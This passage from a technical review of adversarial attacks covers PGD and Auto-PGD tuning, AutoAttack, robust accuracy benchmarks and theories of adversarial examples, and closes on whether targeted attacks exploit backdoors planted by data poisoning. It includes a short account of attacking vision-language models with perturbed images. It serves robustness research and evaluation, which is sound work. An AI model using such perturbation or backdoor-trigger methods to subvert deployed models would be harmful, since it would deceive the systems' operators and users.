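| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only when its steps together could cover the largest budget, 0.30. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not 0.30 as Rajhans and Khawarev say. They attribute PGD's weaker results to repeated clipping at small budgets, but clipping doesn't keep values away from the edge of their interval, because it moves any value outside the interval exactly to the edge. They propose a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, which lets each value just reach the edge if it never changes direction, but their own results favour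 larger steps.

The same arithmetic applies to the T-PGD attacks of Abad and colleagues, who report 20 steps of 2/255. Those steps can move a pixel value by at most 40/255, which is five times a budget of 8/255 but only 1.25 times a budget of 32/255. If they kept these settings for the larger budget, a value starting from the original image would need 16 of the 20 steps to reach the edge of the allowed range. A value that a random start had put at the opposite edge would need 32 steps, so it could not get all the way across.

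PGD can miss adversarial examples even when its steps add up to more than the budget. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that defences that regularise the logits during training can leave the loss with many local optima where PGD gets stuck. On one MNIST model with a budget of 0.3, untargeted PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 left accuracy at 70.6%. With 200 steps of about 0.2, accuracy fell to 39.0%. Repeating that attack from 10,000 random starts and keeping the most damaging result for each image lowered it to 5.0%.

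They also ran targeted PGD toward random labels on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with ε = 16/255. One model used adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version. Another used ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. The table shows the percentage of images each model still labelled correctly.

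| Training | 10 steps of 2/255, one start | 400 steps of 4/255, one start | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

The weakest attack puts the two models in the wrong order, so poor settings can make a comparison misleading even when every model faces the same attack. How much restarts help also depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starts ended at similar losses on their networks, whereas in the MNIST experiment the attack succeeded on some images from only a few starts.

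Several checks can catch these failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. Success should increase with the perturbation budget, and an iterated attack should beat a single-step one. The paper reports that at least 10 random starts work well, and that attacks with ε = 8/255 and steps of one level generally converge in fewer than 1,000 iterations. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that the best step size and number of iterations differ substantially between attacks and between defences.

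### Choosing the step size automatically

Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD to begin with large steps, which explore quickly and make the search less likely to get stuck in a poor region. It shrinks the steps as the search slows, because large steps can keep jumping over a good point where smaller ones would settle. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed interval. Auto-PGD also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. Written for a targeted attack, with η as the current step size and P as clipping, the update is

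z = P( x_k − η · sign(g) )

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}) )

At certain checkpoints the algorithm tests whether to halve η. With 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early steps have longer to explore. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
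- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Each time the step size η is halved, the search returns to the best image so far, because a smaller step makes sense only near a good candidate. If every checkpoint triggers a halving, η falls from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93.

Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD against six versions of fixed-step PGD on the same 43 models they used to compare losses. With untargeted cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Compared with the strongest fixed setting, a step size of ε/4 with momentum, it lowered average accuracy by only a further 0.84 points with cross-entropy and 0.96 points with the margin loss. A well-chosen fixed step is therefore nearly as good on most models, and the main benefit of Auto-PGD is avoiding a badly chosen one. Auto-PGD did worse mostly on defences that hide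 gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

Auto-PGD became part of AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that includes a targeted version aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. Excluding MNIST, the targeted version broke more images than untargeted Auto-PGD with the same type of loss on 35 of 36 models, though it also had more computing time, with nine runs per image against five. Researchers still use both AutoAttack and fixed-step PGD. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack, while *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses fixed-step PGD with 20 steps of ε/4 and three random restarts.

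Auto-PGD still gives every image the same number of iterations. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that this is wasteful, because some images resist even 2,000 iterations while others need few. It proposes shifting iterations from the most resistant images to those on which the attack is more likely to succeed. It also argues that purely random starting points slow the evaluation down.

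## How often do targeted attacks succeed on ordinary models?

On an undefended image classifier with no backdoor, a many-step targeted attack almost always reaches the chosen label. Carlini and Wagner measured this on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images for each. They compared their l-infinity attack with repeated sign steps and FGSM. The table shows the average size of the change, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the success rate in brackets.

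| Data | Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| MNIST | Repeated sign steps | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Repeated sign steps | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) |
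| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.013 is about three of the 255 levels, and the hardest label needed only about five. The two multi-step attacks gave similar results, so the choice between them matters much less than taking more than one step. FGSM's averages cover only the images on which it succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as a success no matter how large a change it needed, so their 100% is not a success rate at a fixed budget. But the average changes set a minimum for that rate. If the average change is m, at most a fraction m/ε of the images can need a change larger than ε. Repeated sign steps, which are essentially T-PGD without the random start, needed an average change of 0.014 for random CIFAR-10 targets, so at least 54% of the images were within reach at 8/255, 77% at 16/255 and 88% at 32/255. The true rates are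 probably much higher, because they could equal these minimums only if every image within the budget needed no change at all, which is unlikely.

### What makes a label easier or harder to reach

The hardest target label took about twice as large a change as the easiest. On MNIST the hardest case was turning a 7 into a 6, one of the few attacks that left a visible mark. Some labels are also a network's default for unusual inputs. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network labelled an all-black image as a 1 and an all-white image as an 8, so an attacker starting from either image would get that label without changing it.

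Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded every time on ImageNet, with an average change of 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely label. Both are smaller than the corresponding CIFAR-10 figures, even though ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. This comparison doesn't isolate the number of classes, because the ImageNet network also takes much larger images, with 268,203 colour values instead of 3,072. If many tiny changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, the larger image helps the attacker.

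Carlini and Wagner go further, saying they can give an ImageNet image any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel. That would change each pixel by one level, or 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, their untargeted attacks needed a change of that size, but targeted attacks needed about one and a half levels for a random label and about two and a half for the least likely label.

ImageNet's extra classes did make the weakest attack, FGSM, fail almost every time. It reached a random target on 51% of CIFAR-10 images but only 2% of ImageNet images, and it never reached the least likely label on ImageNet. Repeating the sign step raised the ImageNet success rates to 99% for random targets and 98% for the least likely label.

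A perfect attacker's success rate never falls as the budget grows, but beyond some point it no longer measures anything about the model. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with a photograph of the target class. Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget just above 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

### How far adversarial training lowers the rate

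Adversarial training is the main defence that has remained effective against stronger attacks. Researchers usually report its effect as robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still labels correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
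|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against 20 restarts of 100 steps. Its accuracy was 93.2% against a single 40-step run and 92.7% against a targeted run of the same length. Network size also mattered. A narrower CIFAR-10 network kept 43.7% accuracy after the same training.

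These 2017 results are the starting point for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. It lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% accuracy under attack. The best entry had reached 59.53% by 2019, 65.87% by 2020 and 73.71% by 2024. The 2024 model, a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, labels 93.68% of unattacked images correctly. It was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. An ordinary network with no defence is at the bottom of the list, and its accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0.0% under attack.

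*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28%. This model is the 2024 leader with an added step, called MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the features. RobustBench ranks it second, because its score falls to 73.10% under an attack that replaces the added step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites attacks tailored to a defence because designers could otherwise fit their defences to the standard test.

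Robust accuracy also sets an upper limit on the success rate for any one target label. If the leading model really classifies 73.71% of the test images correctly under every allowed change, an attacker can push at most 26.29% of them to any one wrong label. The lower limit is weak. A robust accuracy of zero means that every image can reach some wrong label, but with nine wrong labels, that guarantees an average success rate of only about 11% per target. Targeted experiments like Carlini and Wagner's provide the evidence that attackers can reach nearly every label on an undefended model.

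Adversarial training protects less as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks have a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% that a model would get by giving every image the same label.

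It also protects less well when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, with the same image size and 8/255 budget as CIFAR-10, the leading model on RobustBench has 75.22% accuracy without an attack and 42.66% with one. It keeps 57% of its correct labels under attack, compared with 79% for the leading CIFAR-10 model.

The defence lowers accuracy on unattacked images, which may discourage people from using it. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models were less accurate on these images by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100.

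### Why evaluators choose targets when any error counts

An untargeted attack can miss errors by pushing the input toward a class it can't reach, even though any wrong label counts as an error when measuring robust accuracy. Suppose the input is a single number that the attacker may change by δ, between −1 and 1. The correct class's score exceeds class 1's by 0.8 − 0.5δ and class 2's by 0.8 + δ. At δ = −1 the model chooses class 2, but no allowed δ makes it choose class 1. The untargeted margin loss uses whichever incorrect class has the higher score. From a positive starting δ that is class 1, so the search moves to δ = 1 and stops there, with the correct class still ahead by 0.3.

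Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) calculate in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that, in an example of this kind, two random starts find the error 75% of the time. Their alternative, MultiTargeted, does a separate run for each wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y, where y is the correct class. In the example, the run for class 2 succeeds from any starting point.

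Gowal and colleagues prove that targeting each wrong class in turn always works for a linear model if the allowed region is convex. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear, so gradient steps can't get stuck before reaching its highest value. An untargeted search maximizes the largest of these differences, which can have more than one peak, so it may stop at the wrong one. They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two starts, untargeted PGD found 96.16% of the possible errors, but only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable. A good classifier has few reachable wrong classes, so untargeted attacks tend to miss more errors on good classifiers, where careful testing matters most.

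Adversarial training makes deep networks closer to linear around each image. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted left 44.05% accuracy, and a carefully tuned untargeted PGD with the same number of gradient computations left 44.51%. On their MNIST model, which is much less linear, untargeted PGD did slightly better, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

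The choice of attack can also change which model looks more robust. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks at 16/255, one with extra layers to remove noise from its features. The denoising network looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Earlier work had found the denoising network more robust against random targets. Both findings can be true because the extra layers may reduce the number of labels an attacker can reach without reducing the number of images on which the attacker can cause some error.

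AutoAttack, which produces RobustBench's standard scores, combines both approaches. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that gives an error, aimed at the same number of labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

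Croce and Hein made FAB targeted partly to save computation. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at every step, which becomes impractical with a thousand classes. The targeted version only compares the correct class with the target. It was also stronger than the untargeted version on 29 of 32 models, not counting MNIST. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves FAB out of its evaluation because FAB was much less effective than the other attacks on the models in that study.

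The targeted Auto-PGD loss, written as something to minimise, is

(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Dividing by a difference of logits cancels their scale, so a defence can't weaken the attack by multiplying every logit by 100.

For one CIFAR-10 defence, most of the drop in robust accuracy came from changing the attack's loss, but targeting specific labels also found errors that the untargeted search had missed. The defence's originally reported robust accuracy was 66.9%. Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy left accuracy at 69.62%, while the untargeted version of the new loss, with five restarts, lowered it to 36.58%. Targeting nine labels in turn lowered it to 29.73%, and all four attacks together lowered it to 26.93%.

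Neither MultiTargeted nor AutoAttack measures how often an attack produces a chosen label. Their targeted losses only raise the target's score above the correct class's, so a third class may still score highest. That outcome can be counted as an error, but not as a successful attack toward y_t.

### What to expect from an undefended model

The weakness extends to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on the images given to two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. This lowered both models' accuracy on part of VQA v2, a standard test of questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate to begin with, but its accuracy fell less, especially at larger perturbation budgets, so higher accuracy on ordinary images didn't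 mean greater robustness. These attacks only had to cause wrong answers, which is easier than causing one particular answer.

Abad and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons the data and otherwise leaves training unchanged, so their models get no protection from adversarial training. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, repeated sign steps needed an average change of 0.023 to reach the hardest labels. Even if Abad and colleagues' target, class 0, were the hardest label to reach from every image, that average means the attack would succeed on at least 25% of images at 8/255, 62% at 16/255 and 81% at 32/255, and the true rates are again likely to be higher. A high success rate toward one label is normal for an undefended image classifier, so T-PGD reaching y_t on a backdoored model is not by itself evidence that it used the backdoor.

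## Why does the attack use whatever weakness it finds?

Abad and colleagues write that plain targeted attacks are "free to exploit any vulnerability of the model", so nothing forces them to use the backdoor. They give no argument for this, but one follows from how the attack works. The loss depends only on the model's output, and the gradient combines every path from the pixels to that output. Many different perturbations reach an equally low loss. An attacker who succeeds therefore knows that some path to y_t exists, but not which one the perturbation took.

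### The loss depends only on the output

Two perturbations that produce the same logits have the same targeted loss, even if only one activates the features the backdoor relies on. The norm bound doesn't distinguish them either, because it limits how much each pixel changes, not what the changes do inside the network.

The last layer can map many different feature vectors to the same logits. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features computes only ten logits from them, as z = Wφ(x) + b, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Images within the budget may not produce all of these feature vectors, but the loss is the same for any that they do produce.

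### The gradient adds up every path

By the chain rule, the gradient of the target logit with respect to one colour value is

∂z_t/∂x_i = Σ_k W_tk · ∂φ_k/∂x_i

with one term for each feature k. Each ∂φ_k/∂x_i is itself a sum over the units in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Written out in full, the gradient has one term for every path through the network from that pixel to the target logit, and each term multiplies the slopes along its path. The attacker gets only the total.

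Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases the target logit at a rate of 0.5 through features the backdoor uses and decreases it at a rate of 0.3 through features of ordinary objects. Ignoring the other logits, the gradient is 0.2, so T-PGD raises the pixel's value. If the rates were −0.3 through the backdoor features and 0.5 through the ordinary ones, the gradient would still be 0.2. T-PGD would again raise the pixel's value, even though this would reduce the backdoor features' contribution to the target logit.

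A path with no slope at the current image adds nothing to the total gradient. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit responds only when most of a trigger is present, it has zero slope on a clean image, so the attack will miss it unless other changes to the image happen to switch it on. The attack can therefore use any weakness the gradient reveals as the image changes, but the gradient may not reveal every weakness the model has.

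### Different perturbations, same loss

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the endpoint of an attack depends on where it starts. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90°. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, two random points are about 1.4 apart in l2 distance, while each is about 1.0 from the original image. PGD had found separate peaks of similar height. On a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

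These attacks were untargeted, so some endpoints may have had different wrong labels. The right angles also don't rule out a shared weakness, because two perturbations at 84° can still share a component that makes up a tenth of their squared length. If that component points along the gradient, it may account for most of the attack's effect, and much of the rest may be left over from the random starts. Different pixel patterns can also activate the same internal features. The experiment shows that different perturbations can reach a low loss, but not that they use different weaknesses.

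Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found something similar with a targeted search in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave one chosen class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in, using a statistic that is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions. The result was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Part of this figure comes from the starting noise, which already varied in every direction, and the search had no bound ε on how far it could move from its starting point. Still, the result shows that an ordinary network confidently assigns an enormous variety of images to a single label. Across 18 networks, those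 whose sets of such images had fewer dimensions were more robust.

### Same success rate, different weakness

The clearest evidence that success doesn't identify the path comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built a targeted attack that minimises

CE(f(x′), y_t) + average over i of CE(f_i(x′), y)

The f_i are ten networks with the same architecture as f, the network under attack, trained on the same task from different random initial weights. The attack has to make f output the target while the other ten still give the correct label. This steers the attack away from weaknesses the networks share and toward weaknesses that only f has.

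Nakkiran compared this attack with ordinary targeted PGD on CIFAR-10, using a norm bound of 8/255 and ten steps. The table shows how often each attack reached the target label, first on f and then on a newly trained network that neither attack had used.

| Attack | On the attacked network | On a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| PGD with the extra term | 98.6% | 0.8% |

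The success rates on f are too similar to tell the two sets of images apart, but about half of the PGD images also fool a new network and almost none of the others do.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found another difference between the two kinds of image. They made images with each attack at a budget of 16/255, then applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. The PGD images kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

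Nakkiran's attack has an extra term, so it isn't a plain targeted attack. But the images it found are in the same allowed region, and the same network gives them the target label, so a plain attack could also reach them. Which solutions PGD reaches in practice depends on the model's weaknesses, and researchers disagree about what those are.

### Many small effects adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to linearity, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up. When the target's lead over the other classes is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_i, changing each pixel by ε can raise that lead by ε · Σ_i |w_i|. On this account, any direction with a large enough positive dot product with the gradient works, so adversarial images fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets. This would explain why so many perturbations succeed.

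The main evidence is that a single gradient step is often enough to cause a misclassification. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made a deep MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of images. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested images made for that network on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, which suggests that the deep network behaves partly like a linear one. But Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image. Such perturbations would hinder the attack if the network were linear.

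Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the argument itself. They agree that the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but the model's ordinary response to the image grows too, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. Making the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an l2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having 50 times as many pixels gave the attacker almost no advantage.

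They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise on the left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly, so the only way to change its answer was to turn the right half from black toward white, which anyone would notice.

Newer experiments with more realistic images do find an effect of image size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used sets of images designed to isolate the effect of resolution. On one set, raising the resolution from 64 to 400 cut the average squared change needed for a targeted attack by a factor of 26, and for an untargeted attack by a factor of 15. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the networks themselves.

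The linear account explains well how small changes add up once a model has spread its weights over many pixels, but it explains much less about why training produces such weights when a person would rely on something else.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that training produces such weights because they help. A feature, in their definition, is any function g that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

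E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

It is useful but non-robust if an attacker can reverse that agreement within the budget:

E[ min over δ in S of y · g(x + δ) ] < 0

Suppose cats and dogs differ by 0.02 per pixel along some faint pattern. Summed over thousands of pixels, this difference could be a reliable clue, but an attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can make a dog look like a cat to any model that relies on it. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't discourage models from using the pattern.

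To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on every training image and relabelled each altered image as the target class. A photograph of a dog, changed slightly so that the network classified it as a cat, went into the new training set as a cat. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered ones. In one version they picked each target at random, and in the other they chose it according to the original class, so that every dog, for example, became a cat. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images.

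| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more surprising. A network that learned what a person sees in those images would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

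*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the attack had also added faint traces of robust features to the images. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy in the random-target version, so some of that result doesn't depend on fragile features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) In the fixed-target version, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain that result.

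The main objection is that not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with his own attack, and the new network trained on those images classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on images made with PGD. His perturbations fooled the original network without containing anything useful about the target class.

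Nakkiran also described a task with no fragile features at all, in which a network has to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple linear classifier can do this under any perturbation of up to 0.9. But when he mislabelled 10% of the training images and trained a deep network until it had memorised them, a change of 0.01 flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. A footnote in their paper does say this, though the title suggests otherwise.

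Crawford and colleagues measured how much each kind of weakness contributes to targeted PGD. They gave each successful image to four retrained copies of the attacked network. If the copies' average prediction changed about as much as it does between real images of the two classes, the perturbation had altered features of the data. If it hardly changed, the perturbation had exploited a quirk of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the perturbations exploited quirks when ε was small, while those at larger ε mostly altered data features. On an adversarially trained network, that shift came only at around 32/255. Changing ε alone can therefore change which weakness the same algorithm exploits in the same model.

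There is also some doubt about how real the fragile features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used methods that don't need labels to train networks on CIFAR-10 images containing only fragile features. One of these methods, contrastive learning, teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image. With only fragile features, it reached 43% of the accuracy it achieved with natural images, compared with 79% with only robust features. Li and colleagues liken fragile features to a backdoor pattern, which can also predict the label despite being meaningless.

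*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) likewise suggests treating backdoor triggers as a special case of fragile features. This description fits a faint pattern spread over the whole image better than it fits a patch. An attacker limited to 8/255 cannot draw or erase a white square on a dark corner, so a patch trigger could count as a robust feature under the definition above.

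### Features that share dimensions

A third explanation is based on how a network stores its features. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes little interference on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together.

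If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, it adds a_i(v_i · v_j) to the apparent strength of feature j. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the target, which the network can learn to ignore. Activating all 50 at that strength adds 1.0, so the target feature appears to be present even though nothing in the image resembles it.

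In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley trained a toy MNIST classifier with two branches, one of which was constrained to pass all its features through a two-dimensional layer. They then added together two images, the one that most strongly activated a feature of 3s and the one that most strongly activated a feature of 0s. The constrained branch classified the result as a 5 with high confidence, because the direction for 5s lay between the other two. The other branch didn't classify it strongly as any digit. Wilkinson and Anley don't claim that ordinary adversarial attacks work like this.

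The idea that superposition might make networks vulnerable to attack comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features they stored per dimension. The paper was hesitant to extend this to real models. Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature was active. Rarer features led to more superposition, which generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these toy networks superposition and vulnerability each affected the other.

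Gorton and Lewis then tested real networks, ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately than those of standard models, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, and PGD images activated 351.

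Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changes. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the evidence from trained networks depends on indirect measures. The feature counts are hard to interpret too. FGSM images activated only 128 features in the last stage, barely more than clean images did, although FGSM can fool ordinary ImageNet networks. A surge in active features is therefore probably not necessary for a misclassification, and it may partly occur because PGD images produce activations unlike the normal ones the autoencoder was trained on.

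The three explanations can all be true at once. A network could store fragile but useful features in overlapping directions and respond to each almost linearly. The attack doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because all these weaknesses contribute to the same gradient.

### A two-path example

A backdoor gives the attack one more way to reach the target class. A hypothetical example shows how much the attack might use it. The model's input is 1,000 grey pixels, and the target's lead over the correct class is a weighted sum of them. On a clean image the lead is −4, so the model gives the correct label. All the weights are positive and every pixel has room to rise by ε = 8/255, so the best attack raises them all by that amount.

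In one model, the trigger is a patch of 10 pixels, each with a weight of 1. In the other, it is a faint pattern over 500 pixels, each with a weight of 0.3. The remaining pixels in both models have a weight of 0.2 and represent all the ordinary weaknesses.

| | Patch trigger | Spread-out trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of trigger weights | 10 | 150 |
| Sum of ordinary weights | 198 | 100 |
| Gain through trigger pixels | 0.31 | 4.71 |
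| Gain through ordinary pixels | 6.21 | 3.14 |
| Total gain | 6.53 | 7.84 |
| Share through trigger pixels | 5% | 60% |
| Final lead | +2.53 | +3.84 |

Both triggers work when the backdoor's owner uses them. Turning the 10 patch pixels from black to white adds 10 to the lead, and raising the 500 pattern pixels by 0.05 adds 7.5. The attack also reaches the target on both models. In the patch model the ordinary pixels alone are enough, since the attack needs a gain of just over 4 and they supply 6.21. In the spread-out model they supply only 3.14, so at this budget the attack can't succeed without the trigger pixels.

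The attack would also succeed on a clean model with a weight of 0.2 on every pixel, gaining 6.27 and finishing with a lead of +2.27. Someone who saw only the labels would record a success on all three models and could not tell which had no backdoor, which had a backdoor that hardly mattered, and which had a backdoor that the attack needed.

The type of size limit also affects which weakness the attack uses. An l-infinity attack moves every pixel equally, which favours weaknesses spread over many pixels. An l2 attack moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, which would raise the trigger pixels' share to 20% for the patch and 69% for the spread-out pattern. An attacker who could change only 10 pixels, but by any amount, would choose the patch and redraw the trigger exactly.

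Real networks aren't linear, which could move the shares in either direction. If the network responds to a patch only when most of it is present, the gradient on a clean image may not reveal the backdoor. If other patterns can activate the same internal features, the attack may use the backdoor without going near the trigger's pixels. Abad and colleagues report that targeted PGD can reach the same region of feature space as the trigger. An attack given no information about the backdoor will still use it if that lowers the loss.

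## Does the attack go through the backdoor when there is one?

Researchers who have attacked backdoored models disagree, partly because they measured different things. Most ran untargeted attacks and counted how many images got the backdoor's label, y_t. That count shows which wrong label is easiest to reach, but an image can get the label y_t without activating the backdoor. Some researchers also checked whether the attack changed the network's internal features in the same way as the trigger. Neither result applies directly to a targeted attack, which has to reach y_t even when another wrong label would be easier.

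### Where untargeted attacks land

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean model, the attacked images spread about evenly over the nine wrong labels, roughly 11% each. On models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% were classified as the backdoor's target class. They repeated the test with each of the ten classes as the target, and the favoured label changed to match every time, so it was not just a label that is easy to reach on any model. The pattern also appeared with Blend and SIG, a trigger made of faint wavy stripes, and on a dataset of German traffic signs.

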